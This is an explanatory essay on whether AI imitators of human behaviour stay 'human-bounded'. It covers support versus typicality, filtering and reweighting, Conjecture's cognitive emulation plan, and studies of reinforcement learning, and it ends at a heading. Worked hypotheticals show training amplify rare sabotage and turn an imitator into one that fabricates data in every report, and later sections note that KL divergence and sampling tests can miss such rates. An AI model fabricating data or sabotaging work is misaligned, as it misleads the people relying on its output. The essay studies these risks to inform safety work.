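# Human-bounded imitators: what some human might do versus what humans typically do

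## What does it mean to call an imitator "human-bounded"?

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of what people do, so that it learns to do the same. The people in the records are called demonstrators, and the trained system is called an imitator. The records might be steering angles from a car, moves from online chess games, or text. A large language model starts out as an imitator on an enormous scale, because it is first trained to predict the next word in documents written mostly by people. In the simplest method, behavioral cloning, each training example pairs a situation with what a demonstrator did in it, and the system is trained to predict the action from the situation. When given a new situation, the system predicts an action and carries it out.

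Some people who work on AI safety find imitators reassuring. A system that learns by trial and error to maximize a score may find strategies that nobody foresaw, some of them harmful. An imitator learns only from human examples, so one might expect it to stay within the range of what humans do. "Human-bounded" is a name for that hope. But "what humans do" can mean what some human might do or what humans typically do, and a system can satisfy one description while failing the other by a factor of a thousand.

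### Why an imitator needs probabilities

This matters mostly because different people act differently in the same situation, and one person acts differently from day to day. The records leave out most of what made the difference. Suppose half the demonstrators steer left around a fallen tree and half steer right. A system that learns the single steering angle closest on average to theirs will steer straight at the tree. Designers therefore usually have an imitator assign a probability to each possible action and then pick one at random in those proportions. Its output for a situation is a probability distribution over behaviors, and any one behavior is a draw from it.

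The usual training penalty pushes those probabilities toward the human frequencies. For each recorded action, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to that action. Suppose 70% of drivers brake at some junction. A system that gives braking a probability of 0.70 has an average penalty of 0.61. A system that gives it 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, because it gave a probability of only 0.01 to what the other 30% of drivers do. The true frequencies give the lowest possible average penalty. With unlimited data and perfect training, an imitator would therefore reproduce everything its demonstrators do at the rate at which they do it. Real imitators depart from these rates by accident, and developers often change the rates on purpose, for example by discarding the worse demonstrations.

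### Support and typicality at an amber light

In an invented example, 1,000 drivers each see a traffic light turn amber with just enough room to stop. Of these, 700 brake and wait, 270 carry on at the same speed, 29 accelerate, one brakes but then loses patience and drives through the red, and none get out and abandon the car.

The support of this distribution is the set of behaviors with a probability above zero. Going by these drivers, it includes the four things they did but not abandoning the car. Among a hundred million drivers, somebody has surely done that too, so it often helps to speak of effective support, meaning the behaviors whose probability exceeds a stated threshold, so that they turn up within a realistic number of samples. Typicality means showing each kind of behavior about as often as the reference population does. The reference population is the people, and the circumstances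 they acted in, against which one judges what counts as human. A tail is the rare extreme of a distribution, and the term is useful only if one specifies what the distribution measures. The driver who ran the red light is in the tail for lawbreaking, and the driver with the quickest reactions, who may be a different person, is in a tail for skill.

The last term, the probability ratio, is how many times more likely a behavior is in the imitator than among humans. Here are three imitators at the same light, each run 1,000 times.

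| At the amber light | Human drivers | Faithful imitator | Ordinary imitator | Reckless imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and waits | 700 | 700 | 722 | 0 |
| Carries on | 270 | 270 | 278 | 0 |
| Accelerates | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes, then runs the red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Largest probability ratio | | 1 | 1.03 | 1,000 |

All three imitators do only what some human did, so they all count as "human-bounded" on the support reading, which requires that a human might, with some probability, do everything the system does. This includes the reckless imitator, which runs every red light it meets. That imitator clearly fails the typicality reading, which requires the system to show each behavior about as often as people do.

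### One scale from typicality to support

The readings look like rival definitions, but they are the two ends of one scale. Write H(b) for the probability of behavior b among humans and M(b) for its probability in the imitator. Now require, for every behavior b and some fixed number k,

M(b) ≤ k × H(b).

In words, no behavior may be more than k times likelier in the imitator than among humans.

If k is 1, the imitator's frequencies must match the human ones exactly. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if the imitator did one thing less often than humans do, it would have to do another more often, which a k of 1 forbids. If k has no limit, the requirement reduces to the support reading, which forbids only behaviors with a human probability of zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. Every other behavior may occur at any frequency.

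Intermediate values of k are useful. Because the inequality holds for each behavior, it also holds for the total probability of any group of behaviors. If people do something harmful, in whatever form, once in a million occasions, an imitator with k = 20 does it at most 20 times in a million. Keeping only the top 5% of demonstrations by score gives a k of up to 20, so that value is plausible. But the limit does not constrain behaviors whose human probability is 1/k or more. With k = 20, the imitator may do something every time even if only one person in 20 does it. Whether a given k is reassuring therefore depends on how rare the feared behavior is among people, and a k low enough for sabotage may be far too high for white lies.

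The inequality also limits how narrow the imitator can become. Its behaviors must together account for at least 1/k of what humans do, because otherwise its probabilities could not add up to 1 without breaking the inequality somewhere. The reckless imitator puts all its probability on one-thousandth of human behavior, so it needs a k of 1,000.

### Two things that "typical" can mean

Over a million junctions, the faithful imitator runs about 1,000 red lights, because people run them that often. Someone who calls a neighbor a typical driver probably means that the neighbor does the usual things, which describes the ordinary imitator better than the faithful one. An imitator that always brakes would fit that description even better, and its largest probability ratio is only 1.43 (1,000 divided by 700).

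Matching human frequencies and showing only common behaviors are separate properties, although both sit close to the k = 1 end of the scale. An imitator that matches human frequencies commits misconduct at the human rate. One that shows only common behaviors omits rare misconduct, but it also omits rare good acts. Perhaps one driver in a thousand stops to help a cyclist who has fallen, and an imitator restricted to common behaviors never will. A cap of the form above permits this omission unless k is almost exactly 1. Dropping a one-in-a-thousand behavior and spreading its share proportionally over the rest raises the other ratios only to about 1.001, so even k = 1.01 allows it. With any looser k, preserving every human behavior also requires a floor, such as M(b) ≥ H(b)/k. "Typicality" as defined earlier means matched frequencies, including those of rare acts.

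### Whose behavior, in what unit, and of what kind

A value of k means nothing until somebody fixes three other things.

Whether an imitator's behavior is typical depends partly on the reference population. A reckless imitator that runs red lights is hardly unusual compared with ambulance crews on call, who run them all day. The population must specify circumstances as well as people, since the same driver behaves differently at three in the morning. The demonstrators aren't automatically the right comparison either, because people who upload footage of their driving are an unusual sample of drivers.

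The meaning of "human-bounded" also depends on the unit, which may be a single action, a trajectory (a whole sequence of actions, such as a commute) or a person. The 29 drivers in 1,000 who accelerated might be a fixed minority who always accelerate, or every driver might accelerate occasionally. These two cases look the same at one light but differ over a commute with ten amber lights. If there is a fixed minority, about 29 commutes in 1,000 include acceleration at all ten lights. If every driver accelerates independently 2.9% of the time, almost no commutes do. An imitator can therefore match how often people accelerate at each light and still produce some kinds of commute far more or less often than people do.

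A bound can apply to ability, such as how well a driver can brake, or to conduct, such as whether the driver chooses to brake. Limits on ability tend to be support claims, such as "no better than the best human." Limits on conduct usually need to specify how often humans do something, since some human has committed almost every misdeed. The phrase "human-level" can refer to either ability or conduct.

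### Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation

Both readings appear, unlabeled, in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the research plan of the London AI safety company Conjecture. Instead of trying to build the most powerful system possible, the company proposed to build emulations of human reasoning, or CoEms, which would be good at chess for the same reasons that people are. It wanted systems whose limits developers could predict, and considered this a far simpler goal than building an artificial general intelligence with the right values.

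A CoEm is not an imitator in the strict sense. Conjecture wanted to rebuild the steps of human thought from parts that engineers understand, and to minimize "Magic", its word for computation that works although nobody knows how. It contrasted this with uploads, simulated copies of particular human brains, where people would trust the copying process but the copy would remain a black box. An ordinary imitator is closer to an upload in this respect, because nobody can find its limits by inspecting its internals, so any confidence in it comes from its human data. Even so, people hope for much the same from imitators as Conjecture asked of a CoEm.

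Conjecture defines a system bounded to the human regime by its ability. Developers must understand the system well enough to ensure that its capabilities are at human level, and users must be able to keep it from leaving that range by accident. This fits the support reading in that it sets a ceiling at what a human could do. Conjecture did not specify which human, and the gap between a median programmer and the best one alive is large. People would also have to keep the ceiling in place. In an interview around the same time, Leahy said that making a CoEm superhuman would probably be a matter of changing some variables, and that the safety case would then fail.

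The demand that CoEms be "as safe as humans, for the same reasons" requires them to act as humans typically do. The support reading, which requires only that some human might act the same way, would make the demand nearly empty, since some humans are poisoners. People are tolerably safe to live among because poisoners are rare and institutions have grown up around that rarity. Conjecture argued similarly that laws and regulations work because they rest on implicit assumptions about human limits, and a footnote adds emotional, cultural and self-preservational limits to the limits on capability. Those extra limits concern what people are inclined to do, so a ceiling on skill cannot supply them. "For the same reasons" is stricter than either reading, because two systems could show identical frequencies of behavior for different reasons and then act differently in the first unfamiliar situation.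 Conjecture claimed only that we know fairly well where human reasoning holds up, not that it holds up everywhere, so the reference population has to be humans in familiar circumstances.

The strictest demand is that CoEms could replace the people in any arrangement without breaking it or drastically changing how it behaves. Conjecture offered this as a test of whether a developer had really built a CoEm. Passing it requires typical behavior over whole trajectories, with no behavior much more or much less common than it is among people. For example, a payments office might stay honest because one clerk in 50 queries a strange order. If the staff were replaced with systems that behaved only like the other 49 clerks, no behavior would become more than about 1.02 times as likely as before, but the office would lose its safeguard. The word "drastically" allows some change, but Conjecture put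 no number on it.

The further hope that a CoEm in doubt will fail in human-like ways is easier to meet. It requires only that the CoEm's mistakes be ones some human might make, because it concerns the kind of mistake and not the rate. Conjecture also expected that developers could largely factor out emotions, values and desires while keeping the ability to pursue tasks, which is in tension with wanting a CoEm to be as safe as humans are, and for the same reasons.

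Later descriptions of the programme focused more on ability and reliability. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes the building blocks as "human-level AI macros," small modules for specific tasks, with a person in the loop. The company wrote that the design, if done well, would shift the danger from misalignment, where the system itself goes wrong, to misuse, where its user does. Good conduct then depends heavily on the user, who could behave as well or as badly as any human.

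By February 2024 the company was "all in" on the idea, as Leahy (2024) put it in *Conjecture*, and was working with its first business customers. Leahy promised that basic operations would be perfectly accurate, and that a CoEm able to do a task once could repeat it without fault any number of times. Humans don't typically perform like that. A careful clerk who slips once in 100 tasks gets through 1,000 of them without a slip about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that manages it every time is about 23,000 times as likely as the clerk to produce that trajectory, although it is only about 1.01 times as likely to get each step right. Few people would object to the greater accuracy, but the promise shows that the company was now using humans as the standard for which tasks the system could do, and no longer aiming to match human frequencies.

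In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) recast the work that December as "cognitive software," programs for jobs that one could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. Interns are a loose reference population, and the description again concerns what they can do rather than what they typically do. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending. The profile page *Connor Leahy* on the website of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, lists Leahy as its US executive director, now working on policy.

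## What do filtering and reweighting do to human behavior?

A perfect imitator would copy both the good and the bad work of its demonstrators. Developers usually want something better, so they score the demonstrations and then either discard the low scorers (filtering) or count the high scorers more heavily (reweighting). The score might be a reviewer's grade or whether a piece of code passed its tests. The training method stays the same, but the imitator now learns the frequencies of the altered collection. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) on filtered data as imitation of a distribution in which each trajectory's weight is its original frequency times its reward.

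This makes the effects easy to calculate, at least for an ideal learner. As before, H(b) is the probability of behavior b among humans, and M(b) is its probability in the imitator.

### Keeping the top fraction

Suppose a developer sorts the demonstrations by score and keeps the best fraction q. The survivors used to account for q of the total probability and now have to account for all of it, so each counts 1/q times as much as it did:

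M(b) = H(b)/q if b survives, and M(b) = 0 if it does not.

With q = 5%, 1/q is the factor of 20 mentioned earlier. When a behavior scores well on some occasions and badly on others, the filter keeps only some instances of it. The ratio is then the share of instances kept divided by q, which still cannot exceed 1/q.

KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved. It is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, taken over what the imitator does, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. After a clean filter, every surviving behavior has the same ratio, so the divergence is log(1/q), which is 0.69 nats for the top half and 3.00 nats for the top 5%.

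Filtering removes a behavior from the support if every instance of it fails the test. It cannot add a behavior to the support, because zero divided by q is still zero.

### Picking the best of n

Another common method is to draw n samples for the same situation and keep the one with the highest score. To find its effect, give each behavior a rank u, the fraction of human behavior that scores no higher. The median has u = 0.5 and the very best has u = 1. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of that expression is the probability ratio at rank u:

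M(b)/H(b) = n × uⁿ⁻¹.

The ratio reaches n only at the very top and drops quickly below it. With n = 20, a behavior at the 90th percentile becomes 2.7 times as likely, anything below about the 85th becomes rarer, and a behavior at the median becomes only 0.00004 times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, as Mroueh derives in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). For n = 20 that is 2.05 nats, about a nat less than for the top-5% filter, although both methods can make a behavior at most 20 times as likely.

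Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound, though researchers had treated it as exact for years. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The method returns the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The better output can at most double in probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat, which is often true of long texts.

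In the same example with n = 20, the worse output still appears about once in a million tries. It therefore remains in the support but is outside the effective support at any threshold a tester is likely to use.

### Reweighting by reward

A gentler method discards nothing and multiplies each behavior's probability by a factor that grows with its reward R(b):

M(b) = H(b) × e^(βR(b)) / Z.

Here β sets the strength of the reweighting, and Z is the average of e^(βR) over human behavior, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of new to old probability is e^(βR(b))/Z. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Z is at least 1, so no ratio can exceed e^β. Since the exponential factor is always positive, reweighting doesn't change the support, which is the set of behaviors with nonzero probability.

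Few developers apply this formula by hand. They arrive at it through reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. In the KL-regularized form, the developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, KL/β, for moving away from the starting distribution. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that the formula is the optimum. For any candidate distribution, the quantity to maximize equals (log Z − D)/β, where D is the KL divergence between the candidate and the reweighted distribution. Z does not depend on the candidate and D is never negative, so the best candidate is the reweighted distribution, where D is zero.

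In their main case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the starting model is right a fraction c of the time, reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^β/(1 − c + ce^β). For c = 5%, that factor is 10.3 at β = 3 and 19.1 at β = 6, and it approaches 20 as β grows. Stronger reweighting therefore approaches a filter that keeps only the correct answers, which has a probability ratio of 1/c and a KL divergence of log(1/c).

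Best-of-n is also closely related to reweighting. Reweighting gives the same factor, n × uⁿ⁻¹, when the reward is the logarithm of a behavior's rank and β is n − 1. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that for a single output the two methods agree exactly only if the actual reward rises logarithmically with rank. As sequences get longer, the divergence between the two results per word or word fragment shrinks to zero, provided that n grows exponentially with length and the reward is a sum of local terms.

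### Fabricated reports

Suppose a company has 10,000 reports by contractors, and 50 of them (0.5%) contain fabricated data that nobody has caught. Reviewers grade the reports for completeness and clarity. Made-up measurements have no gaps, so assume that all 50 rank in the top 5%. The company keeps the top 500 reports to train an imitator. Fabricated reports make up 10% of that set, 20 times their original share, which is the largest increase a 5% filter allows. The share of honest reports falls from 99.5% to 90%.

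The imitator now writes 10,000 reports of its own. If it has learned the new rates, 1,000 of them contain fabricated data. The company runs the same filter again, keeping only 500 reports. If fabrications still outrank honest work, all 500 are fabricated, and an imitator trained on them fabricates data every time.

Two rounds raise the cap to 20 × 20 = 400. Fabrication started at one report in 200, so a factor of 200 was enough to make it universal, and a behavior half as common among the contractors could also have become universal. No behavior new to humans has appeared, because contractors fabricated data before any training and the last imitator does only that. On the support reading, it is as human-bounded as an imitator trained on all 10,000 reports.

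The other operations produce the same result a little more slowly. For reweighting, the table uses an assumed reward of 1 for fabricated reports and 0 for honest ones.

| Share of reports with fabricated data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 5% | 0.5% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Best of 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 86.5% | over 99.99% |
| Reweight with β = 3 | 0.5% | 9.2% | 67.0% | 97.6% |

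This is the worst case, and the damage depends on how strongly cheating correlates with high scores. If 30 of the 50 fabricated reports had made the cut, the first factor would have been 12. If fabrication had nothing to do with the grade, about 5% of the fabricated reports would have passed, the same as for other reports, and the rate would not have changed.

The effect of filtering or reweighting also depends on how well the imitator learns the altered rates, and one round of real training may leave it far below the caps. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, had a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, attempt 100 counting problems 192 times each, then fine-tuned it only on the attempts that a checking program marked correct. An ideal imitator would then have been right every time on those problems. On new problems, the model's accuracy per attempt rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%,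 depending on the problem set, and some or all of that gain may have come from learning to state the answer in the expected format.

The experiment also showed that a filter changes the mix of situations as well as the behavior in each. About a third of the problems in Chaudhry's mixed set were hard, but the model seldom solved them, so they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts. As a result, the imitator was trained mostly on easy problems.

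### Repeated rounds

Ratios multiply from one round to the next, so a modest filter becomes a drastic one if developers keep applying it. *BOND* (2024) uses this to train a model to produce its own best-of-n answers directly. Taking the best of n from a model that already gives best-of-n answers is the same as taking the best of n² from the original, and M rounds give the best of nᴹ. With exponential reweighting, the strengths add, so two rounds at β = 3 equal one at β = 6.

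Filtering can repeat over many rounds without anyone planning it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) start with the example of the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users pick the one they want enlarged, the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets, and later models may train on them. Choosing one of four multiplies a picture's probability by less than 4 per generation, but the cap after five generations is 1,024. Ferbach and colleagues showed that, with many candidates per choice, t generations amount to KL-regularized reinforcement learning with β = t in the notation used here. If models train only on curated output, the process ends at the original distribution restricted to its highest-reward part, which is the harshest possible filter but still adds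 nothing to the support.

Mixing some of the original data back in restrains the process. Suppose the company makes half of each training set from the unfiltered contractor reports. The fabrication rate then rises to 5.25% after one round and 50.25% after two, where it stays. No human behavior can fall below half its human frequency, but some can still become much more common. If a is the share of original data and each round can multiply the ratio of a behavior's frequency to its human frequency by 20, the largest ratio r must satisfy r = a + 20(1 − a)r. This has a positive solution only if a is above 95%. At 96%, the ratio never passes 4.8, and fabrication levels off at 2.4%.

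Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, found the same threshold in a more realistic model, where people have different tastes and choose inconsistently. With K candidates per choice, they prove that the process settles into a single stable outcome if the share of reference data exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 75% for four candidates and 95% for 20. With no reference data, the process still converges, but a small change in the rewards can lead to a quite different outcome. This makes sense because a tiny advantage for one of two equally good behaviors compounds every round until the other has almost disappeared.

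A KL penalty limits drift only from its reference distribution. BOND moves that reference as training proceeds. ProRL, a long-running reinforcement learning recipe that Wu and colleagues examined, periodically resets the reference to a more recent version of the model. After a reset, the penalty starts again from zero, however far the model has already moved from the people it once imitated.

### Why a small average can hide a large ratio

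Developers commonly report KL divergence to show how far a model has moved from its starting point. Because KL divergence is an average, rare behaviors contribute little to it, and it can be small even if some of them have become much more frequent.

Lightly filtering the data and making sabotage a thousand times as likely can produce the same KL divergence. Suppose people commit some act of sabotage on one occasion in a million, and an imitator commits it on one in a thousand, with everything else scaled down slightly to make room. The ratio for sabotage is 1,000, so sabotage contributes 0.001 × log 1,000, or 0.0069 nats, to the KL divergence. All other behavior together contributes about −0.0010, for a total of 0.0059 nats. A developer who removed the worst-scoring 0.59% of the demonstrations and changed nothing else would get the same total, but no behavior would become more than 1.006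 times as likely.

A cap on the ratio does limit the KL divergence, because if every ratio is at most k, the average of their logarithms is at most log k.

KL divergence also depends on how finely one describes behavior. In the contractor example, the KL divergence after the first round of filtering is 3.00 nats if each report counts as its own behavior, but only 0.21 nats if reports are distinguished only by whether they contain fabricated data. Under either description, fabrication is 20 times as common as it was before filtering.

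A low KL divergence ensures that an imitator rarely produces behavior that is far more likely from it than from humans. The KL divergence is only the mean of the log ratio, and *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the whole distribution of that log ratio. One of its results, applied to an imitator, shows that the share of output at least N times as likely as among humans is at most the KL divergence divided by (log N − 1), for any N above e (about 2.7). In the sabotage case, with N = 1,000, this limit is 0.1% of output, almost exactly the true share. That guarantee would be enough for spelling mistakes, but one occasion in a thousand may be far too many for sabotage.

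Chen and colleagues instead wanted to predict whether a pre-trained model can still produce the rare good answers in its training data. They trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage of those rare answers sometimes got worse. The full distribution of ratios predicted success over many attempts better than KL divergence did.

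### Where developers use these operations

The clearest examples are in robotics, because people often provide the demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes filtering and reweighting as simple changes to behavioral cloning. A developer can keep only the demonstrations with high rewards, or scale each action's term in the training penalty by its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the usual action. An earlier method, *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, applies the top-q filter to single actions by dropping every action whose estimated value falls below a chosen quantile.

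For language models, the filter is usually called rejection sampling. A model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the developer fine-tunes on the successes. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call this a standard way to train agents. *Marathoner* (2026) had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks through three agent programs, then fine-tuned a much smaller model on the 40,820 successful trajectories. Because the demonstrator is a model, a cap on the ratio limits only the distance from Kimi K3. To limit the distance from humans, one would have to multiply that cap by Kimi K3's own ratio relative to humans.

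Developers also apply these operations in sequence. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes using reinforcement learning and rejection sampling to improve the fine-tuning examples, then putting the model through several more stages of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, describes a first stage of reinforcement learning, after which the developers sampled four attempts per question and kept about a million examples that passed their filters. They retrained the original pre-trained model on these examples, then began a second stage of reinforcement learning. The first stage still influences the retrained model, because the examples reflect the preferences that stage instilled.

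*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes KL-regularized reinforcement learning as moving probability around within the pre-trained distribution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) notes that developers do not always include the KL penalty, and that models tend to stay near their starting point even without it because training stops early. Chaudhry's reinforcement learning runs set the penalty to zero.

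Those runs still behaved much like reweighting, in that training made rare successes common without enabling the model to solve new problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98 and the trained ones solved about 96.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with thousands of attempts per question on many of their benchmarks. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, a ProRL model was right on 96% of first tries and its starting model on 12%, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 tries. Across all the benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model could solve. Ideal reweighting cannot cause such losses because it never makes a correct answer less likely, so real training narrows the effective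 support more than the formula implies.

Some methods narrow the range of behavior by design. Ideal reweighting preserves the relative frequency of two equally rewarded answers, but the self-distillation method that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied does not. In that method, a copy of the model grades attempts with one sampled correct answer in its input, so it tends to favor attempts that resemble that answer. Common solutions are more likely to be sampled, so they become more frequent relative to rarer solutions that are just as correct.

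There is also evidence that training can make a practically absent behavior reliable. Clay and colleagues tried to teach models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that began with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after a slow start, but one that began at 0.5% never did, because it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. When they rewarded partial matches, reinforcement learning could teach behaviors whose starting probability was negligible. This fits the formula, in which training can multiply any probability above zero, however small.

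## Does "some human might do it" exclude anything in a language model?

If training can multiply any nonzero probability, the support reading excludes only texts that start at exactly zero. A language model usually has no such texts, so the reading, taken literally, doesn't limit what the model writes. It becomes informative only with a threshold above zero. Researchers who measured reinforcement learning against such thresholds found that a model's behavior can change drastically while the range of problems it can solve hardly grows.

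### Why no text has a probability of zero

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over every token j in the vocabulary).

Exponentials are always positive, so every token gets a probability above zero as long as the scores are finite. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. As Wu and colleagues note, the model therefore gives some probability to every finite text that the generation rules permit, including acts that humans never commit.

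Even a useless model has this property. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution to a hard problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one particular 100-token solution would take about 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts.

The human side of the comparison doesn't exclude any text either, because a person can type any string of characters. Even a proof that no mathematician has found is a text that some mathematician might write. Under the literal support reading, every language model therefore counts as human-bounded, including one that writes only malware.

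Filtering the training data doesn't change this. An ideal learner gives discarded behaviors a probability of zero, but a softmax model only gets close to zero. Developers can create true zeros when they sample from the model. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a combined probability such as 95%. Both Wu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues sampled this way. But whoever runs the model can change the setting, and the method drops tokens with a low probability at that step, whether or not a human would write them.

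### How many samples it takes to see a behavior

Effective support avoids the problem by setting a threshold, ε. The threshold has to apply to kinds of behavior, because almost every individual text is improbable. If the tokens of a 300-token answer have a typical probability of 0.8 each, the model produces that exact answer about once in 10²⁹ attempts, even if the answer is ordinary. Wu and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the correct answers to a question and count the question as accessible if the total, s, is above ε.

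Nobody can add up every possible text, so testers sample instead. The chance of seeing at least one correct answer in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

On the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guesser is right once in 1,000 attempts on average, so s is 0.001. Its chance of at least one right answer to a problem is 0.1% in one attempt, 6% in 64, 63% in 1,000 and 99.97% in 8,192. With enough attempts, it would appear able to solve nearly the whole exam.

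If a behavior never appears in a test, the test only puts an upper limit on how often it occurs. After 8,192 attempts without a success, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that s is below 0.00037, or about one in 2,700. For n attempts, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Likewise, a tester who samples a model 8,192 times and never sees sabotage has not ruled out a rate of one in 3,000. At that rate, a system that people use a million times a day would commit sabotage about 333 times a day. The lowest rate that a test can rule out may therefore be much too high for deployment.

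Chen and colleagues connected the sampling budget to the probability ratio. Suppose a specialist gives some answer half the time and a model gives it once in 2,000 attempts, a ratio of 1,000. Getting that answer from the model takes on the order of 1,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues proved that picking the best of N attempts succeeds, up to constant factors, when few of the desired answers have a ratio above N, and that in general it cannot succeed otherwise. They call the share of desired answers with a ratio above N the coverage profile.

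They also point out that researchers usually can't compute such ratios against the source of the training data, because the true probability of each response is unknown. For human text, no one can therefore check directly whether a model has stayed within human effective support. Researchers instead compare a trained model with the model it started from.

### Which questions a model gains and loses

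Wu and colleagues made this comparison for eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. The questions covered mathematics, science, coding, logic and factual recall. In the main comparisons, each model made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at every mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at every other question.

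They then sorted the questions by whether each model had solved them at least once. These are the full counts for the second version of ProRL:

| | Trained model solved it | Trained model never solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Starting model never solved it | 48 | 793 |

The trained model solved 2,436 questions, and its starting model had already solved 98% of them. All eight trained models lost more questions than they gained, though the difference was small for the largest ones.

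Some of this turnover is chance. If two models each solve a question once in 2,048 attempts on average, each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in that many attempts. Almost half the time, exactly one of them will, and the question will count as a gain or a loss even though both models have the same success rate. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain why losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

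The comparison also depends heavily on the number of attempts. Wu and colleagues tested an earlier ProRL model and its starting model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and checks. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved at least once.

| Puzzle and model | 1 attempt | 8 | 64 | 512 | Largest number tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, starting model | 0% | 2% | 20% | 46% | 100% (8,192) |
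| Dice, trained model | 18% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coloring a 20-point graph, starting model | 0% | 2% | 19% | 37% | 90% (4,096) |
| Coloring a 20-point graph, trained model | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs, starting model | 4% | 14% | 28% | 34% | 40% (1,024) |
| Counting legs, trained model | 28% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The starting model solved none of the dice puzzles in its first four attempts. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that training created the ability to solve them, but one who allowed 8,192 attempts would have concluded that training added nothing. Wu and colleagues classify the 20-point graphs as a real gain, but the starting model was still improving quickly at 4,096 attempts and might have caught up with more. On leg counting, the trained model did better at first and then stopped improving, while its starting model went on to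 solve more.

Formatting may explain part of the difference on these puzzles. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and mostly used the expected answer format, while its starting model often did not. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and loosened the answer checking to compensate, but they still list more reliable formatting as a possible source of the gains. They also raise the possibility that the starting model could already do each part of a puzzle but rarely got them all right together.

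### Staying inside the old support while behaving differently

The hard graph-coloring puzzles are the clearest case of training greatly changing how often a model succeeds without changing whether it can succeed at all. Training made success on the first try eight times as common, but a test that recorded only whether each model ever succeeded in 2,048 attempts would show no difference.

This is good news for correct answers, but the same kind of test would also miss the spread of fabricated reports in the contractor example. A guarantee that training adds no new behavior therefore doesn't limit how often the system does the worst things it could already do.

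The change can also be very small at the level of individual tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated responses with the original model, but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Each substitution also influenced what the original model generated next, and the responses became nearly twice as long.

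Given 256 attempts per problem, the trained and untrained models scored about the same, at 61.4% and 61.6%, but their typical responses were easy to tell apart. Across 16 responses to a problem, the untrained model averaged 15.6 different openings and the trained model 3.2. The trained model usually started with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 before training.

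### Why training loses answers it could have kept

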